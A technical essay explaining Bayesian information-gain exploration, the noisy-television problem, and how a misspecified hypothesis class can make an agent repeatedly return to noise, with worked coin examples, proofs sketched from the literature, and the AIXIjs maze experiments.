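# How a wrong model class can make an information-seeking agent return to noise

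## Information gain, irreducible noise and the noisy television

An information-seeking agent is a learning system that chooses actions to learn from their results. Researchers build such agents mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, because many tasks give rewards so rarely that a program acting at random may never receive one. A common solution is an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus that the program computes for itself from what it has just observed and that keeps it exploring. Statisticians have used a similar idea since the 1950s to decide which measurement to take next.

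The choice of bonus matters most where the world contains pure chance. Television static is always new, but an agent soon has nothing left to learn from it. If the bonus is for failed predictions, the agent can keep earning it from the static forever. A bonus for *information gain*, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs, should disappear once the agent has learned that the screen shows only noise. This reasoning depends on the agent being able to believe that the screen shows only noise.

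### Beliefs, and what one coin flip does to them

The agent has a world model, which predicts what it will observe after each action. In the Bayesian version the world model is a set of hypotheses, each with a probability. The *hypothesis class* (or model class) is the set of descriptions of the world to which the agent gives some probability. A hypothesis $h$ assigns a probability $p(o \mid h,a)$ to every observation $o$ that might follow an action $a$. The agent's probabilities over hypotheses before an observation are its *prior*, and those after it are its *posterior*. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

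$$p(h\mid o,a)=\frac{p(o\mid h,a)\,p(h)}{p(o\mid a)},\qquad p(o\mid a)=\sum_h p(h)\,p(o\mid h,a)$$

The denominator $p(o\mid a)$ is the agent's overall prediction, an average of what the hypotheses predict, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a coin is either fair or loaded to land heads 80% of the time, and an agent gives each hypothesis probability 0.5. The agent then predicts heads with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. If the coin lands heads, the probability that it is fair falls to 0.25/0.65, about 0.38, and the probability that it is loaded rises to 0.40/0.65, about 0.62. Tails would move the probabilities further from 0.5, to about 0.71 for the fair coin, because the loaded coin lands tails only 20% of the time.

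The usual measure for the size of such a shift is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which expresses how badly a distribution $Q$ stands in for a distribution $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. For example, it is 0.32 bits per flip when someone expects the loaded coin and gets the fair one, but 0.28 bits when they expect the fair coin and get the loaded one.

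*Realised information gain* is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior after one actual observation:

$$\mathrm{IG}(o)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(h\mid o,a)\,\|\,p(h)\big)$$

In the example, heads yields 0.039 bits of information gain and tails would have yielded 0.137. *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, by Itti and Baldi, proposed information gain as the definition of surprise and distinguished it from improbability. An observation that every hypothesis makes equally unlikely is a strong outlier, but its information gain is zero because it does not change the probabilities of the hypotheses.

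The agent can compute a realised gain only after the event, which is awkward for planning, as Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out. To choose between actions it needs a forecast. *Expected information gain* is the average realised gain that the agent predicts for an action:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(a)=\sum_o p(o\mid a)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(h\mid o,a)\,\|\,p(h)\big)$$

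For the first flip this comes to 0.65 × 0.039 + 0.35 × 0.137, or about 0.073 bits.

There is a second way to write the same number, and most of what follows depends on it. It uses *entropy*, $H[p]=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, the uncertainty in a distribution measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the loaded coin 0.72. (The agent's uncertainty over its hypotheses before any data, its *prior entropy*, is also 1 bit here.) By Bayes' rule the ratio of posterior to prior, $p(h\mid o,a)/p(h)$, equals $p(o\mid h,a)/p(o\mid a)$. Put that ratio inside the logarithm, and replace the weights $p(o\mid a)\,p(h\mid o,a)$ by the equal product $p(h)\,p(o\mid h,a)$:

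$$\mathrm{EIG}(a)=\sum_h p(h)\sum_o p(o\mid h,a)\log_2\frac{p(o\mid h,a)}{p(o\mid a)}$$

Splitting the logarithm of the fraction into a difference then gives

$$\mathrm{EIG}(a)=H\big[p(o\mid a)\big]-\sum_h p(h)\,H\big[p(o\mid h,a)\big]$$

Expected information gain is the entropy of the agent's overall prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions under each hypothesis. For the coin, the overall prediction of 65% heads has an entropy of 0.934 bits and the average under the two hypotheses is 0.861 bits, so the difference is again 0.073 bits.

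In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues valued this form because the agent doesn't have to update its beliefs separately for every possible result. They also gave what became the usual interpretation, that the agent looks for observations where each hypothesis makes a confident prediction but the predictions disagree. Some earlier methods had dropped the average entropy per hypothesis and kept only the entropy of the overall prediction. This does no harm if the noise is the same everywhere, because the missing term is then a constant. If the noise varies, an agent using such a method keeps returning to the noisiest region.

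Every term in the formula comes from the agent's own beliefs rather than from the true process that generates the observations, so the forecast can be no better than the agent's hypotheses.

### The noisy television

Suppose the coin is fair and the agent keeps flipping it. After 20 flips with 10 heads, the probability that the coin is loaded has fallen to 1.1%, and the expected information gain from the next flip has dropped from 0.073 bits to 0.003. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the probability that it is loaded is about two in ten billion. An agent that earns its bonus from prediction error, by contrast, keeps earning it. One common form of this bonus is *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed. Surprisal on a fair coin averages 1 bit per flip, whether on the twentieth flip or the thousandth, because nobody can predict a fair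 coin any better.

This is the noisy-television problem, which is older than its name. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker et al., 2021) traces it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, when rewarding raw prediction error was a new idea. The first remedy, from the same year, rewards the agent when its prediction errors shrink over time, an approach now known as *learning progress*.

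Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the noisy television in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agent had to cross a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward only at the far end. Agents that received only this reward never found it, while agents with an added bonus for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some of the long runs still ended with an agent that reached the goal consistently. Because these agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, the experiment does not show how long curiosity alone would have kept them at the television. The paper also states that even an agent with a perfect model of the maze receives, on average, a bonus equal to the entropy of each transition, and so it seeks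 out the transitions with the most entropy.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a newer test in which the reward from noise can be calculated exactly. The agent moves through a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each of which shows it a pattern of 200 binary pixels. In the left half the patterns are fixed, and in the right half every pixel is a fresh coin flip at each visit. The best possible guess for the random pixels is one half, which leaves an error of 0.5 on each and a total (the square root of the summed squares) of about 7.07. Training cannot push the average error below that, so an agent that is rewarded for prediction error keeps collecting reward at every visit. An agent that knew the pixels were fair coin flips would gain no information from them.

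Itti and Baldi noticed the same contrast when they compared measures of what draws the human eye in video clips. They remarked that a shower of randomly coloured pixels continually excites simple feature detectors but "rapidly becomes unsurprising" by their definition. Psycholinguists have since used the example too, and *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls it the snow-screen paradox. Caron and colleagues show the effect in a group of neural networks fitted to data whose noise was concentrated in one region. They computed the entropy of the prediction and the expected information gain across the whole range. Entropy peaked in the noisy region, but expected information gain stayed low there because the networks had seen plenty of data and agreed with one another.

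So an agent that follows information gain should leave the television, but it may take a long time to do so. Hou, An and Du (2025) say in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that methods that try to separate noise from ignorance do eventually escape, but that most of them need either strong built-in assumptions or a lot of data to tell the two apart, and that noise dominates their early exploration. Hou, An and Du still consider robust exploration near a noisy television an open problem.

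### Chance, ignorance and a class that is too small

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between noise and ignorance by comparing whether a coin will land heads or tails with whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person might think both answers equally likely in each case. A dictionary settles the Swahili question, but even the best model of the coin gives only probabilities. *Irreducible noise*, which much of the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty, is randomness that no amount of data makes predictable. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it.

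In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the terms of the entropy formula only estimate what many researchers take them to measure: total uncertainty (the entropy of the prediction), noise (the average entropy per hypothesis) and ignorance (the expected information gain). How far the agent's predictive uncertainty will actually fall once it has the data depends on the process that generates the data, which the agent's beliefs need not match. With limited data, the estimate of that fall can be very inaccurate.

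The two-way division also has no obvious place for an agent whose hypotheses are all wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count uncertainty about the choice of hypothesis class as epistemic because a better class would remove it. Others count the resulting error as aleatoric because no amount of data removes it while the class stays the same. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes both views and concludes that the answer depends on the definitions one starts from. The disagreement is partly about labels, but an agent can make errors that come from its hypotheses and that more of the same observations will never correct. A two-way division does not separate these errors from the others in whichever category they are placed.

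Research on curiosity had already given such errors a box of their own. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, listed four reasons why a prediction may fail:

- The predictor has seen few similar examples.
- The thing to be predicted is random.
- The model is misspecified: it lacks some necessary information, or its class is too limited to fit the target.
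- The training procedure fails to find the best predictor in the class.

Prediction error is a useful guide to exploration only when it comes from a shortage of examples. Error from randomness produces the noisy television. Misspecification is listed as a separate cause, and the maze paper from the same year had warned that an "impoverished model class" can lead to exactly the same trouble in a world with no true randomness. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" proposes a method that avoids both causes by having the agent predict something deterministic that its predictor can represent. It also credits methods that reward improvement in prediction with avoiding both. The coin example supports that claim for randomness, at least for information gain, but doesn't test it for misspecification, because one of the agent's two hypotheses was true.

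A hypothesis class is *well specified* when it contains the process that generates the data, and *misspecified* when it does not. The guarantees for information gain concern the well-specified case. Caron and colleagues prove that the bonus fades to zero, assuming that the agent's prior gives weight to the true dynamics or to descriptions arbitrarily close to them. In the abstract of *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), David MacKay compares three criteria for choosing informative measurements and notes that all of them assume a correct hypothesis space, "which may prove to be their main weakness". Gruber and colleagues (2023) observe in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that, with the arrival of large neural networks, people came to assume without much discussion that the class is big enough to contain the true process.

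*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly draw a hypothesis from their posterior, act on it and learn from the outcome. When the model class is misspecified, the posterior may concentrate on a wrong hypothesis, or it may keep moving however much data arrives. These agents do not seek information, so the result does not directly apply to agents that do, but it means we cannot assume in general that enough data will settle an agent's beliefs.

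If we replace the fair hypothesis in the class with a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, the agent can believe that the coin is loaded towards heads, believe that it is loaded towards tails, or be unsure which. When it considers the two equally likely, it predicts a 50% chance of heads, which is exactly right because the actual coin is fair. But the expected information gain from the next flip is still 0.28 bits, almost four times what it was at the start of the earlier example. Will a long run of fair flips reduce this gain to zero, as it did when the fair coin was in the class?

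## Why noise becomes boring when the model class contains it

The agent lost interest in the fair coin because there was only a limited amount to learn and one of the agent's hypotheses was true. A short proof shows that the total information gain is therefore limited, and one specific step of the proof relies on one of the hypotheses being true.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent that has no outside reward and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Early versions sought out observations they had considered improbable, which works in a deterministic world. There, every hypothesis predicts each observation with certainty, so the average entropy per hypothesis is zero and the entropy of the overall prediction equals the expected information gain. When the world involves chance, the two are no longer equal, and the entropy-seeking agent gets distracted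 by noise, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter define a knowledge-seeking agent, KL-KSA, whose goal is information gain itself. It works with any countable hypothesis class, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. They show that the agent "does not consider noise to be information" and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take.

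### How much the agent expects to learn

Write $H_t$ for the entropy of the agent's beliefs after $t$ observations, so that $H_0$ is the prior entropy, and $G_t$ for the expected information gain of observation $t$, which the agent computes just before making it. The realised gain from one observation can be split into two sums:

$$\sum_h p(h\mid o)\log_2 p(h\mid o)\;-\;\sum_h p(h\mid o)\log_2 p(h)$$

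The left-hand sum is minus the entropy of the posterior. For the other sum, average over the observations that the agent expects. The posterior then averages back to the prior, because a Bayesian agent cannot expect its own beliefs to move in a particular direction, and what remains is the entropy of the prior. On average, then, the gain equals the fall in entropy. If we add up the gains from $n$ observations, all the entropies in between cancel:

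$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}G_t\Big]=H_0-\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[H_n]\;\le\;H_0$$

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the same identity in words: the amount an agent expects to learn about its environment equals the number of bits it needs to identify the environment minus the number it expects to still need afterwards.

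The agent computes this average, like each single forecast, entirely from its own beliefs, so the limit holds whether or not any of its hypotheses is correct. By itself, the limit does not determine how much gain the agent will collect from a real television.

### From the agent's predictions to real observations

The agent's probability for a whole sequence of observations $D$ is the weighted average $\sum_h p(h)\,p(D\mid h)$. One term in this sum belongs to the true hypothesis $h^*$. Call its prior probability $w$. None of the other terms is negative, so

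$$p(D)\;\ge\;w\,p(D\mid h^*)$$

If $w$ is one third, for example, a sequence that really occurs in 3% of runs has a probability of at least 1% for the agent. The agent cannot badly underrate anything that actually happens. Since $G_t$ is never negative either, the real average of the total can exceed the agent's own average by a factor of at most $1/w$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}G_t\Big]\;\le\;\frac{H_0}{w}$$

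*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) proves this for an observer that predicts a sequence without choosing anything, as an agent does when it stays in front of the television. The proof requires that the prior have finite entropy and give the true hypothesis positive probability. If $w$ is zero, the inequality before the division reduces to $0 \le H_0$, which places no limit on the real total.

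The limit is on the average over many runs, and a single run can exceed it. But the gains are never negative, so the chance that a run's total exceeds ten times the limit is at most 10%, and with probability 1 the total is finite. The expected gain must therefore approach zero. The number of observations from which the agent still expects to gain at least some amount $\varepsilon$ is at most $H_0/(w\varepsilon)$ on average, though these observations need not come early.

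The step from the agent's average to the real average works for KL divergence but not for the fall in entropy after each actual observation. Entropy can rise when an agent that is 90% sure of one hypothesis sees evidence against it. Measured by entropy, the agent has then lost information, although KL divergence counts the change in its beliefs as a gain. The two measures have the same average under the agent's own predictions, but not necessarily under the real distribution of observations.

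### An agent that chooses where to look

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, extend the argument to Inq (for "inquisitive"), an agent that also pursues an ordinary reward. At each step Inq usually takes the action that looks best for reward, but with probability $\rho$ it follows an *expedition*, a plan of $m$ steps chosen for its expected information gain. The probability $\rho$ is proportional to that expected gain, up to a cap, so Inq explores less when it expects to learn less.

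Their Lemma 4 extends the earlier formula for expected information gain from single observations to whole expeditions. The expected gain is the KL divergence between each hypothesis's predictions and the agent's overall predictions, averaged over the hypotheses using the agent's current probabilities for them.

Lemma 6 then shows that the probability of exploring goes to zero. Inq collects the full gain from an expedition of $m$ steps only if it completes the expedition. Because it decides afresh at every step whether to continue, it does so with a probability of only about $\rho^m$. Cohen and colleagues therefore bound the sum of $\rho^{m+1}$ over all time. In each term, $m$ of the factors approximate the chance of completing the expedition, and the remaining one is at most a constant $\eta$ times the expected gain. The average of the sum is at most $m\eta H_0/w$, which has the same form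 as the limit for the passive observer, including the division by $w$.

An agent might also stop exploring because it has settled on something false. Lemma 5 rules this out by showing that the true hypothesis never loses all its weight. Follow the reciprocal of the agent's probability for the true hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies this reciprocal by $p(o)/p(o\mid h^*)$ after each observation $o$, and the real average of the multiplier is

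$$\sum_o p(o\mid h^*)\,\frac{p(o)}{p(o\mid h^*)}=\sum_o p(o)=1$$

So the reciprocal may change from step to step, but on average it stays the same. Such a process is called a *martingale*, and by a standard theorem, a martingale that never goes below zero converges to a finite value with probability 1. If the probability of the true hypothesis sank to zero, its reciprocal would grow without limit, so this has probability 0. Lattimore and colleagues use a quantitative version, in which the chance that the true hypothesis ever falls to a tenth of its prior probability is at most 10%, however long the agent watches.

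Together the lemmas show that Inq loses interest in an expedition only as its predictions for that expedition become correct. The expected gain of any expedition is at least the current probability of the true hypothesis times the divergence of the agent's prediction from the truth. If the expected gain goes to zero while that probability stays above some positive number, the divergence must go to zero too. Cohen and colleagues use this result to derive their main theorem, that Inq's expected reward approaches the best achievable.

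The Inq paper explicitly assumes that the true environment is in the model class and has positive prior probability. It calls this "a very unassuming assumption" for its own class, which contains every environment that a computer program could simulate. No computer can run Inq with a class that large. The paper notes that the agent becomes computable with many smaller classes, such as a finite one, but the assumption is then less modest.

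### A coin with three hypotheses

Suppose an agent thinks a coin lands heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and gives each hypothesis a prior probability of 1/3. The prior entropy is $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits. If the coin is fair, $w$ is 1/3 and the limit on the real average total is 4.75 bits.

The agent's overall prediction for the first flip is 50% heads, which has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with a bias of 1/4 or 3/4 has an entropy of 0.811 bits, so the average entropy across the hypotheses is 0.874 bits. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.126 bits. After 20 flips with 10 heads, the agent gives the fair coin a probability of 90%, and the expected gain falls to 0.019 bits. After 100 flips with 50 heads, it is about 0.0000002 bits.

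After one head, the probabilities of the three hypotheses are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A second head would lower the fair coin's probability from 1/3 to 2/7, and a tail would raise it to 2/5. The reciprocals of these are 3.5 and 2.5. A fair coin produces heads and tails equally often, so the expected reciprocal is 3, the same as its current value, as the martingale property requires.

The real total for the fair coin must be below the limit of 4.75 bits, because the agent would also gain information from the other two coins. The agent can eventually tell the three coins apart, so on its own predictions it expects to gain the whole 1.585 bits. That figure is the average of the real totals for the three possible coins, so the three totals add up to 4.75. The limit is loose because it includes the totals for all three coins, not just the fair one.

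The slack grows with the number of hypotheses. For 1,000 equally probable hypotheses, the prior entropy is about 10 bits and the limit is nearly 10,000. Lattimore and colleagues prove a limit of $6\ln^2K+14\ln K+8$ nats for $K$ equally probable hypotheses, or about 560 bits for 1,000 hypotheses. Below about forty hypotheses, the simple limit is tighter. They also show that the limit cannot be lowered to the prior entropy in general, because for every $K$ the real average total exceeds $\tfrac12\ln^2K-1$ nats for some class and truth.

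The gains an agent expects can add up to more than 10 bits even when it has only 10 bits to learn. Imagine an agent that opens 1,000 boxes in order, looking for a prize that happens to be in the last one. Before opening each box, it expects to learn something, mostly because the prize might be there. Each time, it finds the box empty and learns less than it expected. Its forecasts add up to about 43 bits, but it gains only 10. So an agent can keep overestimating what it will learn even when its model class contains a correct hypothesis, but only up to a limit.

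### An unknown probability instead of a list

Most practical models have adjustable parameters instead of a list of hypotheses. For example, an agent might consider every probability of heads between 0 and 1. The objective stays the same, and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) writes the knowledge-seeking agent's goal directly as information about a model's parameters. But the limit $H_0/w$ is useless here, because identifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many digits, which makes the prior entropy infinite, and any single value has a prior probability $w$ of zero. The class is still correctly specified, because it contains the true value. The prior also gives positive probability to every interval around that value, which is the kind of condition Caron and colleagues use.

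After $n$ flips the agent's beliefs about the probability of heads form a peak whose width is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Four times as many flips make the peak half as wide, which amounts to one more binary digit of the unknown number. The total information gain therefore grows like $\tfrac12\ln n$ nats, and the next flip adds about

$$\tfrac12\ln(n+1)-\tfrac12\ln n\;\approx\;\frac{1}{2n}$$

With $d$ unknown parameters, the $n$th observation gains the agent roughly $d/(2n)$ nats if the model is regular, meaning that its predictions change smoothly with the parameters, the data carry information about each parameter, and the true values are not at the edge of the permitted range. The total gain, about $\tfrac d2\ln n$, has no upper limit, but the gain per observation goes to zero.

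"Bounded" thus means something weaker for this agent than for the agent with three hypotheses. This agent's total information gain grows without limit as it keeps watching, but the gain per flip shrinks, so it will leave the television as soon as anything else offers more than the next flip. After 100 flips it still expects to gain about 0.007 bits from the next one, tens of thousands of times as much as the agent with three hypotheses expects.

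How soon the agent gets bored depends heavily on the number of parameters. If a television has 200 black-and-white pixels and the agent learns a separate probability for each, then after 1,000 frames of static the next frame still offers about 0.1 nats (0.14 bits), slightly more than the first flip of the three-hypothesis coin. The agent eventually gets bored, but a source with many unknown parameters can hold its attention for a long time, even when the model class is well specified.

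Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Lattimore and colleagues prove their results for continuous classes. Lattimore and colleagues describe the extension as intuitively straightforward but technically challenging. Larger systems must also approximate the posterior, often with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights. Hou and colleagues consider such methods theoretically appealing but too computationally demanding to scale easily to images or robots.

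### The AIXIjs experiments

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis, built browser software that runs small versions of these agents. The world is a maze on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. One cell contains a dispenser that pays a reward on 75% of visits. Three knowledge-seeking agents explored the maze for 200 steps, with 50 runs for each configuration, and Aslanides counted what share of the reachable cells they visited. The agents differ only in what they value:

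- The Kullback-Leibler agent values a fall in the entropy of its beliefs, which on its own predictions has the same average as information gain.
- The Shannon agent values surprisal.
- The Square agent values observations with a low predicted probability, without taking the logarithm.

Each agent ran with two model classes. In the location class the agent knows the maze, and its hypotheses differ only in where the single dispenser is. In the tile class the agent starts without the map and learns about each cell separately.

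| Agent | Cells visited, tile class | Cells visited, location class |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 98.8% (± 0.9) | 77.2% (± 20.6) |
| Square | 86.9% (± 7.8) | 66.2% (± 27.4) |
| Shannon | 72.7% (± 10.0) | 65.9% (± 29.6) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations. The information-gain agent comes first in both columns, but the gap between its two scores is at least as interesting. With the location class, the agent learns everything it can from a single reward at the dispenser. Its posterior entropy drops to zero, every action becomes equally worthless to it, and it then wanders at random. The spread is large because the agent found the dispenser almost at once in some runs and only after exploring the whole maze in others. The Shannon and Square agents stay at the dispenser because its irregular rewards are the only randomness left.

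With the tile class, finding the dispenser teaches the agent nothing about the other cells, so it keeps exploring. It also never becomes fully certain about any of them, because after $n$ visits to an empty cell, its probability that the cell is empty is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. At step 200 of one run, the agent had already visited every reachable cell many steps earlier and still had a little to learn, much like the agent with the unknown coin. One caveat to the 98.8% figure is that the exact entropy of the tile class took too much computation, so the program used a substitute based on each cell's probability of containing the dispenser.

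A separate experiment, "Hooked on noise", put a noise tile next to the agent's starting position. The tile emits random observations from a set so large that each one is less probable than anything else the agent expects to meet. The Shannon and Square agents stopped there and watched it incessantly, while the Kullback-Leibler agent ignored it and explored normally. According to Aslanides, the Kullback-Leibler agent did so because watching the tile does not change the entropy of its posterior.

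An agent expects to learn nothing from noise that all its hypotheses describe in the same way. The hypotheses in the location class differ about the dispenser but share the rest of the world's layout and dynamics, presumably including the behaviour of the noise tile. If so, the expected information gain from the tile was zero before the agent first looked at it. The agent with three coins had to learn that its coin was fair, whereas the programmer gave this agent a correct description of the noise in every hypothesis.

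## Watching noise with only wrong hypotheses

The limit $H_0/w$ no longer applies when the true hypothesis has prior probability zero. An agent with only wrong hypotheses might still get bored with noise for another reason. The simplest agent to test this on applies Bayes' rule exactly and watches a single source without choosing anything. Whether its total gain stays finite depends on whether one of its hypotheses is closer to the truth than the others.

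### One hypothesis is closer

Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent thinks it lands heads either 25% or 60% of the time, with equal prior probability. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.25, or 2.4, which adds 1.26 bits to the log odds. Each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.75, which subtracts 0.91 bits. Heads and tails are equally frequent, so the log odds move about 0.18 bits per flip towards 60% on average.

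KL divergence gives the same figure. The hypothesis of 25% heads has a divergence of 0.208 bits per flip from a fair coin, and the hypothesis of 60% has 0.029, a difference of 0.18. The *closest hypothesis* in a misspecified class is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, here 60%.

After $n$ flips the drift has moved the log odds by about $0.18n$ bits, while chance fluctuations grow only in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so the drift eventually dominates. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds favour the 60% hypothesis by about 230,000 to 1, and the expected information gain from the next flip has fallen from 0.093 bits to about 0.0000016. Over an endless run the realised gains add up to a little under 3 bits on average, which is more than the prior entropy of 1 bit but still finite. The agent therefore loses interest in the coin while still wrongly predicting 60% heads, and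 it never corrects that prediction.

The martingale argument from the well-specified case does not work here. A head multiplies the odds of the 25% hypothesis against the closest hypothesis by 0.417, and a tail multiplies them by 1.875. The average factor is 1.146, so the odds grow on average, even though they shrink to zero in almost every run. A few runs with unusually many tails account for the growing average. The proof has to use the logarithm of the odds instead.

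Extra data can also make this agent's predictions worse. If it gave the 25% hypothesis a probability of 2/7 and the 60% hypothesis 5/7, it would predict exactly 50% heads. As it then becomes certain of one hypothesis, its prediction moves away from 50%.

The coin is a special case of a result from Berk (1966), *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, which showed that under certain conditions the posterior eventually concentrates on a particular set of hypotheses. The agent settles on a single hypothesis if the set has only one member, but with several members the posterior need not converge to anything within the set.

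Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend the result to very large classes and calculate how fast the posterior approaches the closest hypothesis. They assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The prior must also give enough weight to hypotheses near the closest one, and the class must not be too complex for the amount of data. In one application, a Bayesian who fits a curve assuming normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve when the errors are distributed differently.

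Most observations, including television pictures, are not independent. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) allows for dependence. Its main condition is that, for each hypothesis, the average amount per observation by which it predicts worse than the truth settles to a constant in the long run. The prior must also give very little weight to hypotheses for which this average settles slowly. The posterior probability of any set of hypotheses then goes to zero if their long-run averages are all worse, by some margin, than the best in the class.

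However, there may be no closest hypothesis. In Shalizi's example, a source produces zeros and ones, and the ones always come in blocks of even length. Under each hypothesis, the probability of the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of past symbols and is never zero. None of the hypotheses is correct, but using more past symbols always allows a better one. The posterior therefore keeps moving to hypotheses that use more past symbols, yet the agent's predictions converge to the correct ones.

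An agent with an adjustable parameter can lose interest in noise sooner when its model class is wrong. Suppose an agent initially considers every probability of heads from 60% to 100% equally likely. As it watches the fair coin, its beliefs concentrate just above 60%, in a range whose width shrinks like $1/n$ with the number of flips $n$, instead of $1/\sqrt n$. After 1,000 flips, half of them heads, it expects about 0.000017 bits of information from the next flip. The agent that considers every probability from 0 to 1, including the true one, still expects 0.0007 bits, about forty times as much.

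So misspecification alone is not enough to make an agent return to noise, and gain can stay bounded even when the class cannot represent the noise.

### Two hypotheses are equally close

If we remove the fair coin from the three coins the agent considered in the well-specified case, it considers only 1/4 and 3/4. Both diverge from the fair coin by 0.208 bits per flip, so the drift disappears. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three and each tail divides them by three. After any sequence of flips, the odds are $3^k$, where $k$ is the number of heads minus the number of tails.

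For a fair coin, $k$ is a simple random walk, which moves up or down by one with equal probability. It returns to zero infinitely often with probability 1. Every return puts the agent back at the even odds it started with. By the entropy formula, the expected information gain is then 1 − 0.811, or 0.189 bits, however many flips the agent has already seen.

| Lead of heads or tails | Probability of the favoured hypothesis | Expected gain from the next flip (bits) |
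|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.189 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.143 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.070 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 0.027 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 0.010 |

To find the total, count how often the walk visits each value of $k$. After $t$ flips, the probability of a particular small lead is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi t)}$ if $t$ and $k$ are both even or both odd, and zero otherwise. Adding this up over $n$ flips gives about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ visits to each value. The expected gains at all the possible leads, with heads ahead or tails ahead, add up to 0.698 bits. The agent's forecasts therefore add up on average to about

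$$0.698\,\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}\;\approx\;0.56\,\sqrt n\ \text{ bits}$$

After 10,000 flips, the exact sum is about 55 bits, slightly below the approximation because the walk visits larger leads a little less often.

The realised gain is a little higher still, and its sum has a neat form. Let $q$ be the agent's probability for 3/4 at some lead and $q'$ its probability when heads are one further ahead. The gain from moving up and the gain from moving back down add up to

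$$\mathrm{KL}(q'\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q')=(q'-q)\,\log_2 3$$

because the two states differ in their log odds by $\log_2 3$. Over all neighbouring pairs the differences $q'-q$ add up to 1, so the gains add up to $\log_2 3$. The walk takes each of these steps on half of its visits to the state where the step begins. The average realised total is therefore about $\tfrac12\log_2 3\,\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, or $0.63\sqrt n$ bits. After 10,000 flips this comes to about 62 bits, for an agent that began with only 1 bit to learn.

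The total gain has no limit, but the average gain per flip still falls towards zero, roughly as $0.28/\sqrt n$ for the forecasts. Around the 10,000th flip it is 0.0028 bits, about forty times what the agent with a continuous range of probabilities from 0 to 1 expects at that point, because that agent's gain falls like $1/n$.

In a single run the decline is uneven. At the 10,000th flip, the agent is more than 98.8% sure of one of its hypotheses in about 96% of runs and expects to learn almost nothing from the next flip. These periods of confidence can be very long. In about half of all runs of 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails are never equal during the last 5,000. But they eventually become equal again, and the agent's interest then returns in full.

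A source with many parts smooths out these swings. Suppose the agent watches the television with 200 random pixels again, but considers only the probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 for each pixel. After 1,000 frames, it is still unsure about some 25 pixels, meaning that neither hypothesis has more than 99% probability. On average, it expects to gain about 1.8 bits from the next frame, while the agent that learned an unrestricted probability for each pixel expected only 0.14 bits at that point. The agent with wrong hypotheses needs about 150,000 frames to get that low.

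### Why the agent does not expect this

The total information the agent expects to gain in the future still cannot exceed its current entropy, which is at most 1 bit with two hypotheses. So the agent can collect 62 bits and still expect at most 1 more.

The agent's forecast of its own doubts is just as far off. After seeing four more heads than tails, it is 98.8% sure that the chance of heads is 3/4. It calculates a 2.4% chance of ever returning to even odds between its hypotheses, since a coin with a 75% chance of heads would rarely lose such a lead. With a fair coin, the actual chance is 100%. The agent treats each return as a rare accident, and Bayes' rule doesn't make it keep track of how often they happen, because they are equally improbable under both of its hypotheses.

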